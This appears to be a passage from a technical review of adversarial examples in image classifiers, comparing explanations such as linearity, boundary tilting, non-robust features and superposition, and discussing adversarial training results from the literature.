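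The model misclassified 1.6% of unmodified test digits and 99% of digits attacked at ε = 0.25. The attack succeeds on a linear model exactly when ε exceeds the image's max-norm distance from the decision boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁. So nearly every test digit lay within 0.25 of the boundary in max norm.

The corrected loss looks much like L1 weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small. Weight decay minimises

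softplus(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁,

where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both expressions contain ‖w‖₁, but weight decay adds it outside the softplus and adversarial training puts it inside. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this an important advantage, because the penalty inside the softplus can fade once the model is confident enough. Suppose that ε‖w‖₁ is 2. For a digit that the model gets right with a score of 10, the attack raises the loss from 0.00005 to 0.0003. For a digit that it gets wrong by 5, the loss rises from about 5 to about 7. Weight decay charges the same λ‖w‖₁ in both cases. They added that the penalty might never fade, since a model that already fits its training data badly would only fit it worse.

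Galloway and colleagues dispute that the penalty disappears in practice. If ρ is an image's max-norm distance from the boundary, counted as negative when the image is misclassified, the adversarial loss equals softplus(‖w‖₁(ε − ρ)). When ρ is greater than ε for every training image, larger weights push the loss towards zero and the penalty disappears. For any image with ρ below ε, larger weights raise the loss. Galloway and colleagues trained the 3-versus-7 model on attacks of size 0.25 and ended with 96% accuracy on ordinary digits and 71% on attacked ones. About 29% of the test digits therefore still had ρ below ε, and the penalty remained. The weights kept shrinking during training until only a few were nonzero. Setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced the resulting model to guessing.

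This settles the matter for that model at that ε, and the original paper had allowed for such a case. The direct comparison with weight decay is less informative. Goodfellow and colleagues ran it on a neural network, where training on attacks of size 0.25 went well but an L1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller penalties allowed the network to learn but didn't improve its test results. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that L1 decay overestimates the danger in a model with many classes, because no single change to an image can line up with the weights of every class at once. Galloway and colleagues object that this is one result from one trial, and that the paper doesn't report testing weight decay on the logistic regression model.

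They ran that experiment, setting the initial weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and training with a penalty on the L2 norm of the weights. The error under attack at ε = 0.25 fell from 99% to 59%, while the error on ordinary digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. Training from random weights with an L1 penalty reduced the error under attack to 43%, with about the same loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. A linear model can evidently be much less fragile than the original one, so the 99% error resulted from the weights that ordinary training happened to produce as well as from linearity.

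Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the sign of the weights, viewed as an image, has no recognisable connection to 3s and 7s. According to Galloway and colleagues, the sign function hides the connection by giving full strength to pixels near the edge of the image, where the weights are almost zero. When they used the gradient without the sign, the shape of a 3 appeared in attacked 7s, and vice versa. They judged the resulting images ambiguous even to a human reader.

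### Attacks on networks that are not linear

Goodfellow and colleagues extended their argument from logistic regression to deep networks on the grounds that engineers design these networks to behave almost linearly. Gradient descent works best when a unit's output keeps changing as its input changes, so designers choose nearly linear units. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A maxout unit computes several linear functions and outputs the largest result. Older sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but designers tune them to stay mostly on the steep part in the middle. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that an attack designed for a linear model should damage all of these networks.

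The best-known demonstration, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier built at Google, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the fast gradient sign method changed every pixel value by 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On its own, the pattern of changes looks like coloured static, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

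The error rates come from smaller images. On CIFAR-10, a maxout network misclassified 87.15% of attacked images at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Preprocessing had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε isn't directly comparable with the values for MNIST.

| Model | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
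| Softmax regression, a linear classifier for ten digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 91.1% | not given |
| Multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An ε of 0.25 is about 64 times the precision of an 8-bit image, so the premise about precision gives no reason to expect the right answer here. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice in a footnote, arguing that MNIST pixels show little more than "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate a change of this size, and that people can still read the digits. That is a sensible standard, but it relies on a judgement about human readers instead of a fact about cameras. The panda example comes closest to the original premise, which concerned changes too small to record. Its ε of 0.007 corresponds to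 one brightness step on the scale GoogLeNet uses, which is the smallest change an 8-bit file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of such a crude, single-step attack as evidence for linearity, but it is fairly weak evidence. The theory could have failed this test, because a single step would often have missed if the loss had bent sharply within the permitted range. But the attack only needs the loss to be high enough at the end of the step, so a loss that curves steadily upwards would work as well as a straight one, or better.

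In a second experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 forwards and backwards along the attack direction and recorded the score that a maxout network gave to each digit at every value of ε. The scores were piecewise linear in ε. The label was correct only in a narrow range around the original image, and the wrong labels were stable over long stretches, so an attacker who overshoots still causes an error. This counts strongly against the earlier suggestion that adversarial inputs are scattered among ordinary ones as the rational numbers are among the reals.

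The straight segments are weaker evidence. A maxout network is built from a finite number of linear pieces, so its response must become exactly linear far enough along any line. The theory depends on the response close to the image, which the experiment shows for only one image and one network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later examined this region and found more bends in the attack direction than in random directions.

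A linear model also becomes more confident the further an input lies from its decision boundary, even if the input resembles nothing in the training data. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to models trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a model gave some digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made it on 59.8%. The theory predicts false confidence in both models, but it does not explain why softmax regression, which is linear, made fewer errors than the maxout network.

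### A less linear alternative

If linearity causes the problem, less linear models should be less vulnerable. Radial basis function (RBF) networks are one such family. Each RBF unit stores a template and responds less strongly the further an input is from it, in any direction. A shallow RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of attacked MNIST digits, but its confidence in those errors averaged only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. It gave none of the random noise images a confident label.

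A system could use that drop in confidence to refuse suspicious inputs. But the fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that relies on the gradient, and Biggio and colleagues had already seen networks look safe only because their scores were too flat for a gradient to guide the search. The RBF network may have benefited likewise, and a more patient attacker might have found confident errors. An RBF unit also generalises poorly, because it recognises only inputs near its template and so cannot handle much ordinary variation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep versions, but every model non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its own training data. They inferred that the properties that make a network easy to train also make it easy to attack, and hoped that better optimization methods would remove the conflict.

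Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy thought that networks could be made robust. A linear model can't give two training images different outputs and also hold its output constant around each of them, since its score changes at the same rate everywhere. A network with a hidden layer can do both if the layer is large enough. The difficulty is finding such a function through training, and ordinary training does not require the output to stay constant around each image.

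The results in the table count against two rival explanations. The first was that classifiers fail because they only learn to tell classes apart, and that a generative model, which also learns what real inputs look like, would be safer. The deep Boltzmann machine, which is generative, misread 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a single model can't rule out every form of generative training, but the result shows that being generative is not enough. The second explanation was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging would remove. The twelve maxout networks started from different random weights and saw the training images in different orders, but their average still misread 91.1% of attacked digits.

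### Why different networks share their errors

The same ensemble provides good evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues designed the attack against only one of the twelve networks, the ensemble's error was still 87.9%. The other eleven must have misclassified many of the same examples, since one network could hardly have outvoted them. However, all twelve had the same architecture and training data, so this was an easier test of transfer than that of Szegedy and colleagues, who trained networks on separate halves of MNIST.

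Linear models show how such transfer could work. Suppose an attacker computes the change from one model's weights and uses it on a second model, and the weights of both have the same size. The change to a pixel helps the attack if the two models' weights for that pixel have the same sign, and hinders it otherwise. If the signs match on a fraction p of the pixels, the shift in the second model is ε·m·n·(2p − 1). In the example with 784 pixels, a 60% match gives a shift of 1.96, which is a fifth of the full 9.8 but more than five times the typical effect of random noise. The attacker can make up for a poor match with a larger ε, which fits the much stronger transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw after scaling up their changes.

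The networks also tend to give the same wrong answer, which is harder to explain. If an attack only pushed images out of their proper class, two models could assign them to different wrong classes. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all networks trained by current methods resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so the networks are vulnerable to changes in the same directions.

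To test this, they attacked a deep maxout network and gave the images that fooled it to two shallow models. Softmax regression chose the maxout network's wrong label for 54.6% of these images, and an RBF network did so for 16.0%. When softmax regression was also fooled, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that about 65% of the images fooled softmax regression and about 29% fooled the RBF network. Much of the gap between 54.6% and 16.0% therefore arises because the RBF network was fooled less often.

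The hypothesis predicts the linear model's much closer agreement. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to explain, because random guessing among the nine wrong digits would produce agreement in only about 11% of cases. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the RBF network agrees with softmax regression at nearly the same rate, 53.6%, and infer that it too has a strong linear component. But models might also agree because an altered 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, which would affect linear and non-linear models alike. The test compared the models' answers rather than their weights or gradients, so it can't separate these two reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the errors that networks have in common.

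## Whether linearity is the cause

Critics of the linear explanation mostly accepted its first premise, that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its input. They disputed the other three: that small changes add up in high dimensions, that neural networks behave almost linearly, and that attacks transfer because networks learn similar weights.

### Whether high dimension makes small changes dangerous

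The fast gradient sign method shifts a linear model's score by ε‖w‖₁, which grows with the number of inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score w·x grows too. If the new inputs and their weights resemble the old ones, doubling the number of inputs doubles both quantities, and the attacker needs the same ε as before.

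They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, interpolating the new pixels and adding a little noise. A linear support vector machine misclassified 2.7% of test digits at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% took changes with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these norms by the square root of the number of pixels gives typical changes of 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so having about 50 times as many inputs made almost no difference to the change needed per pixel.

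Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. Moving an image with a black right half along these weights turns that half grey at the boundary and white beyond it, so the image belongs to the new class by the time the model assigns the new label with high confidence.

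Goodfellow and colleagues wrote only that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, so one linear model without them does not contradict their text. It does show that linearity and high dimension are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, and that the data must matter as well.

Suppose that every input averages 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1, and that a linear classifier adds the inputs up. With 100 inputs, the total averages 20 or −20 and its noise has a standard deviation of 10, so the classifier is right about 98% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, the total averages 2,000 or −2,000 with a noise standard deviation of 100, and the classifier is almost never wrong. In both cases, an attacker can reverse the average total by moving every input by 0.4. As Tanay and Griffin argue, adding inputs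 does not make the attack any smaller. The calculation suggests that it makes the classifier highly accurate on evidence so weak in each input that a change well below the noise level can reverse it. Enlarging the digits added no such evidence, because the interpolated pixels repeated information from the original ones. In the half-noise images, every informative pixel differs between the classes by the full range of brightness, so no small change can reverse it.

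### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the observation that real images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images. These images can be pictured as dots on a sheet of paper, with the two classes at opposite ends. The classifier's boundary is then a flat board that cuts through the paper between them. The board can stand upright or lean until it is almost flat against the paper. It cuts the paper along the same line either way, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. But when the board leans, a dot can reach it by rising slightly off the paper.

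In Tanay and Griffin's formal version, the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. If the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, and the data are normally distributed, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of images. The untilted boundary is that of the classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image. Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between this classifier's weights and those of the classifier under study.

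They attribute strong tilting to overfitting. When they replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, a support vector machine with a suitable penalty on its weights tilted by only 3% of a right angle. Without the penalty, it fitted every corrupted training image and tilted by 97%. The perturbations in its adversarial examples were barely perceptible and looked like static, much like the one added to the GoogLeNet panda, even though the model was linear. On the 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from 5% to 92% as they weakened the penalty, and test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. They conjectured that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of the same overfitting, which better regularisation might cure.

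Two of their own results count against that hope. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance and chose the penalty that performed best, test error fell to 1.2%, but the tilt was 95% of a right angle. When they instead rescaled along the main directions of variation, test error was 1.5% and the adversarial changes were about 10⁻¹⁸. Neither classifier had overfitted in the ordinary sense of doing badly on new data.

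Other papers use the same idea. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the hypothesis that training stops moving the boundary once it classifies the images correctly, which can leave the boundary close to them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. None of this requires a curved boundary, so tilting mostly narrows the linear explanation by specifying which linear classifiers are fragile.

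### How straight a network is between an image and its attack

The claim that networks behave almost linearly is easier to measure. In a network of rectified linear units, each unit is either on or off, and the network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches. Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute every point at which a unit switches along a given line. They applied it to two lines from a test image, one to the image perturbed by the fast gradient sign method and the other to the image with an equally large random change.

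If the network were exactly linear over that distance, the line in the attack direction would stay within one linear piece, but it usually crossed many. For normally trained networks, it had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random line, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that their results falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

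The number of pieces alone does not justify that conclusion, because a function with many pieces is still nearly linear if their slopes are nearly equal. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece on the way to the attacked image. The average difference exceeded 250%.

That result is more damaging because the gradient at the image poorly predicts the gradients further along. However, the figure mixes changes in the gradient's length with changes in its direction. If every component of the gradient grew to three and a half times its original size, the difference would be 250%, but no sign would change and the attack would still change every pixel in the right direction. Images on which the network starts with almost no gradient could also inflate the average. The explanation depends on a steady slope along the attack direction,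 which neither measurement isolates.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) give some evidence for the linear explanation in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They designed an attack that accounts for how the loss curves near the image and tried it on an MNIST network with smooth units. The curvature was so slight that the best change to the image was almost the same as the one the plain gradient gives. In another test they searched only the region around each digit where the network is linear, and still found an adversarial example for 93% of test digits, so linear behaviour near an image can be enough to make a network vulnerable. Only 17% of those examples also fooled a second network, though, compared with 95% for the usual gradient attack.

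Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines in input space. If too much linearity caused the problem, these networks should be more fragile. But the predicted rise in loss is ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient, so it depends on how steep the network is, and a network that is straight and nearly flat around an image is safe there. The vulnerable networks would therefore be better described as too steep in too many directions than as too linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had already allowed for this by arguing that a robust function must be flat around each training image and still change between images, which makes it very linear close to the data and very non-linear overall.

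### The directions that networks share

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks resemble the same linear classifier and so share its weak directions. Tramèr and colleagues, including Goodfellow, tried to count those directions by looking for mutually perpendicular changes to the input that each raise the loss enough to cause an error.

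If the loss is roughly linear, only a limited number of perpendicular changes to an input can each cause an error. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and let r₁, …, r_k be perpendicular changes of length 1, each with g·rᵢ ≥ α‖g‖, where α > 0. The squares of the components of g along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖², so kα² ≤ 1 and k is at most 1/α². If an error needs only a fifth of the rise in loss that a step of length 1 along the gradient would bring, α is 0.2 and up to 25 perpendicular attacks are possible.

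With an L2 limit of 5 on MNIST, they found an average of 44 such directions for a simple fully connected network, 25 of which also fooled a deeper one. Random combinations of them fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, the type normally used for images, they found an average of only 15 directions that fooled the first, 2 of which also fooled the second. An L2 limit of 5 is also fairly loose, at about 0.18 per pixel. *PubDef* (2023) repeated this kind of analysis on three CIFAR-10 images and found some evidence of a low-dimensional set of attacks when the source networks were robustly trained.

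The networks' decision boundaries were also close together. On MNIST, a digit was on average 1.64 from the source network's boundary in the attack direction, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart in that direction. An attack that goes slightly past the first boundary therefore crosses both. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the line from one digit to a digit of another class.

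The most direct support for a shared linear component is an attack that uses no network. Tramèr and colleagues subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3, then moved every test digit a distance of 4 along the difference, towards the other class, which left the digits readable to people.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
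| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The convolutional network was the most accurate of the four and the least affected, so the linear component explains less about the models people use in practice.

Tramèr and colleagues then showed that attacks do not always transfer between models. They altered images of 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative without the other, but a quadratic model can use it by multiplying the two pixels. Before the alteration, over 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small changes still fooled each model, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other. Two models share errors when they rely on the same patterns, which depends largely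 on the data.

### Patterns that predict the label and are easy to reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples mainly to the data. They argued that natural images contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label, and that ordinary training rewards a network for using them.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

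E[ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. The sum of the 10,000 faint inputs in the earlier calculation is such a feature if the attacker is allowed to change each input by 0.4.

To separate the two kinds of features, Ilyas and colleagues first took a network that had undergone adversarial training. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced the same response in the network's last hidden layer, then gave it the original's label. In the new images, only the features that the robust network uses should carry information about the label. A fresh network trained on these images in the ordinary way did well on the original test set, both with and without attacks. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the fresh network was accurate but had almost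 no robustness. Both fresh networks were trained the same way and only one was fragile, so neither ordinary training nor the use of nearly linear units can be enough to cause fragility.

Their best-known experiment goes the other way and tries to leave only non-robust features:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and change the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class. On CIFAR-10 the change had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, or about two brightness steps per pixel value.
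3. Label the changed image with the target class. A person sees a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and no others.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (fewer, broader classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

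Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the visible content is misleading because every image of a given class has the same wrong label, so a network that learned only what people see would get almost everything wrong. The network trained on these images scored 43.7%, which must come from the tiny changes. The changes towards "cat" must therefore contain something also present in real photographs of cats.

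The account also predicts which networks should share errors. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images made for one network, ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. The comparison covers only five architectures, but the result fits the idea that networks share fragile features.

### The replies to the experiment

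Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random targets. Random labels on their own make visible features uninformative, but pushing an image towards "cat" may also make it look very slightly more like a cat to a person, and a network could learn from that. Goh estimated that robust features explain at least 23.5% accuracy, out of a total of 88%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that such leakage occurs but answered that it cannot explain the version with fixed targets, in which visible features point firmly to the wrong class. The lower fixed-target figures of 43.7% and 64.4% are therefore safer evidence.

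Eric Wallace suggested in the same discussion that the second network might be copying the first, and showed that networks can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial changes. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs, a second network trained on that label can learn that frogs are green. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since copying the first network's associations would help on real images only if those associations were useful there.

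Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no useful features in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. At each step, he pushed the image towards the wrong class for one target network and towards the right class for ten other networks. He then tested the examples on a newly trained network. Separately, he repeated the mislabelling experiment, relabelling each class as the next one in the list.

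| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training on the examples | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, max norm | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 norm | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 norm | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack still fooled its target network about 99% of the time, so adversarial examples without useful features are plentiful, though they hardly transfer. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise and, correctly, that the result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer. They also maintained that networks trained on their fixed-target images learn the hidden features better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's results for the standard attacks, which used larger changes, support this for the L2 norm but show the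 opposite for the max norm.

He also gave an example in which overfitting alone made a network fragile. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 trained to fit nearly all the labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. The example closely resembles Tanay and Griffin's corrupted half-noise images, but uses a deep network.

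The same classifier can fit both explanations. Suppose that one measurement averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.01 or −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 400. It relies heavily on the direction in which the data hardly vary, so a change of 0.02 to the second measurement reverses its usual answer. Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for normally distributed classes. Tanay and Griffin regarded extreme reliance on such directions as a mistake, but in this example it is correct because the second measurement is the better guide to the label. The mislabelled images show that at least part of this reliance is also not a mistake in real networks.

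Later work on transfer mostly fits the view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer to more kinds of network than attacks made on ordinary ones. Its explanation is that ordinary networks rely on small, localised patterns that differ between architectures, although close relatives such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201 share them.

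### Geometry and shortage of data

Two further explanations need no assumption about what the network has learned. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), another paper by Gilmer and others, studied data on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, where most of a sphere's surface lies close to any line that divides it in half. Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Even if all the errors are in one cap, the best arrangement for the defender, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is about 2.33/√3072, or 0.04, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. On this view, any classifier with a small error rate has errors near almost every point, unless that rate is practically zero.

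Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the figure does not apply to them. The argument also does not explain why two networks would misclassify the same inputs. Ilyas and colleagues add that networks trained on their altered images were much more robust, although the images had the same number of dimensions.

The other explanation is a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), by Schmidt, Santurkar and others, argues that a learner can need far more examples to withstand attacks than to be accurate. The data with 10,000 faint inputs illustrate this. A learner that has seen only one example can use that example's values, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, as weights. The score on a new point averages 400 with a standard deviation of about 100, so the learner is nearly always right. But most of its weights are noise, and an attack that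 changes each input by only 0.1 can exploit them all, lowering the score by about 810. Averaging 100 examples removes most of the noise. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 200, so the classifier still gets the right answer.

This shows that more data can be necessary, but not that it will be enough. AlexNet learned from ImageNet's very large training set and was still easy to fool. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a larger training set may even help a network find fainter features that an attacker can reverse.

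### Features that share directions

The most recent account draws on the superposition hypothesis. A layer with 512 numbers can represent at most 512 features as directions at right angles to one another. The hypothesis holds that networks represent many more by letting these directions overlap, which works because most features are absent from most images. Each active feature then slightly activates others, and the network learns thresholds that suppress this interference.

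Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can push the interference between features above the thresholds that normally suppress it. Suppose that a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 200 others, and that the network ignores values of that feature below 0.5. An ordinary image that fully activates three of the others produces interference of 0.3, which has no effect. An attacker who raises all 200 by 0.05 produces interference of 1.0, which is above the threshold. As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up to a large one, but here the changes are to features rather than pixels.

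Overlap is common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. In its experiments on synthetic data, superposition was enough to make a model vulnerable, and it attributes the transfer of attacks between networks to similar patterns of interference. The evidence from real networks is less direct. The paper's tests on deep networks compare patterns of attack with overlaps in the final layer and do not recover the features of intermediate layers, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The review also reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of how many features share each dimension. Adversarial training lowers the estimate, but it also changes much else in a network.

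*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks designed as changes to the input image worked nearly as well on other classifiers as on the original. Attacks designed as changes to a hidden layer mostly failed to transfer, with some exceptions at the first layer. Networks evidently arrange their internal numbers differently even when they respond to the same patterns in an image. This fits an explanation based on features of the data. Superposition could still cause fragility, but similar interference would have to occur despite those different arrangements.

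Random noise does far less harm than an attack of the same size. This result is well established, but nearly every explanation of adversarial examples predicts it, so it can't be used to choose between them. Better evidence comes from whether attacks transfer between models and from the effect of more training data.

| Account | Transfer | Random noise | Larger training sets | What has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
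| Linearity | Strong between models with similar weights | Mostly cancels out | Little help | Shifting digits by the difference in class averages fools several models; gradients change far more along the attack than the account assumes |
| Boundary tilting through overfitting | Weak if each boundary fits the accidents of its own training set | Rarely points at the boundary | Should help | Fitting wrong labels does cause fragility; transfer between networks trained on separate data counts against overfitting as the only cause |
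| Useful, non-robust features | Strong between models that learn the same features | No definite prediction | Little help, since the features are real | Training on mislabelled images works; attacks without useful features hardly transfer |
| High-dimensional geometry | No reason to expect it | Much weaker than an attack | Help only by making errors extremely rare | The effect of noise fits; transfer remains unexplained |
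| Too little data | No reason to expect it | Mostly cancels out | Necessary, perhaps not sufficient | Holds in simple mathematical models; large image sets have not removed the problem under ordinary training |
| Superposition | Strong if networks have similar patterns of interference | Mostly cancels out | Little help without more dimensions | Holds in synthetic models; evidence from deep networks is mainly correlation |

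## Training on worst-case inputs and measuring the result

Ordinary training takes no account of an attacker. Adversarial training does, by training the model on adversarial examples made against its current state. The usual statement of its goal comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and δ for the attacker's change, the learner should

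choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the learner solves the outer minimization. If the average worst-case loss is close to zero, hardly any input has a permitted change that makes the model err.

Each training step therefore attacks the input and then makes an ordinary update on the attacked input. In the three-word spam filter, with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), the example email was (1, 1, 1), its score was 0.6 and its hinge loss was 0.4. If ε is 0.2, the worst permitted change turns the email into (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), which lowers the score to 0.28 and raises the loss to 0.72. A gradient step on this altered email, with a step size of 0.1, changes the weights to (0.88, −0.38, 0.38). The spammer can attack again, but the worst loss at the new weights is only about 0.45.

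For a neural network, unlike a linear model, nobody can compute the inner maximum, so everything depends on how well an attack approximates it.

### The results of 2014

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that weighted ordinary and attacked digits equally. They generated the attacks with the fast gradient sign method and made new ones as the network changed. Adversarial training reduced error on ordinary test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and its error was 1.14%, but with it the error averaged 0.782% over five runs. That was the best published figure for networks that don't use the arrangement of the pixels, though it was not statistically distinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

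Error on digits attacked with the fast gradient sign method fell much further, from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so rejecting low-confidence inputs would not have screened them out.

Training on random noise gave almost no protection against attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, its error under attack was 86.2%. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, it was 90.4%. The network learns little from random noise because the noise mostly cancels out.

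In the paper, attacks designed against the original network caused 19.6% error in the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from attacks designed against that network itself. This should have raised suspicion, because an attacker who knows the target's weights ought to do at least as well as one who uses another network's.

### Why the resistance was partly an illusion

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. After training on fast gradient sign examples, the network was more accurate on attacked images (88.7%) than on ordinary ones (76.6%), at an ε of 8 brightness steps out of 255. The paper calls this "label leaking". The attack computes its gradient from the true label, so the pattern it adds to the image carries information about that label, and a network that sees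 enough of these patterns can learn to infer the label from them.

Kurakin and colleagues reported that label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking without true labels too. It suggests that the trained network's loss can fall in the attack's direction, in which case the perturbation makes the input easier to classify without encoding its label. Label leaking explains little of the 2014 result. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined that MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, while the drop in error from 89.4% to 17.9% amounts to about 7,150 digits.

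After removing the leak, they found a more serious problem. They trained Inception v3 on one-step attacks aimed at whichever label the network considered least likely. At an ε of 16 brightness levels, the trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly under that attack. Under an attack that took many small steps towards the same kind of target, it classified 1.5% correctly, compared with 0.7% for a network without any defence.

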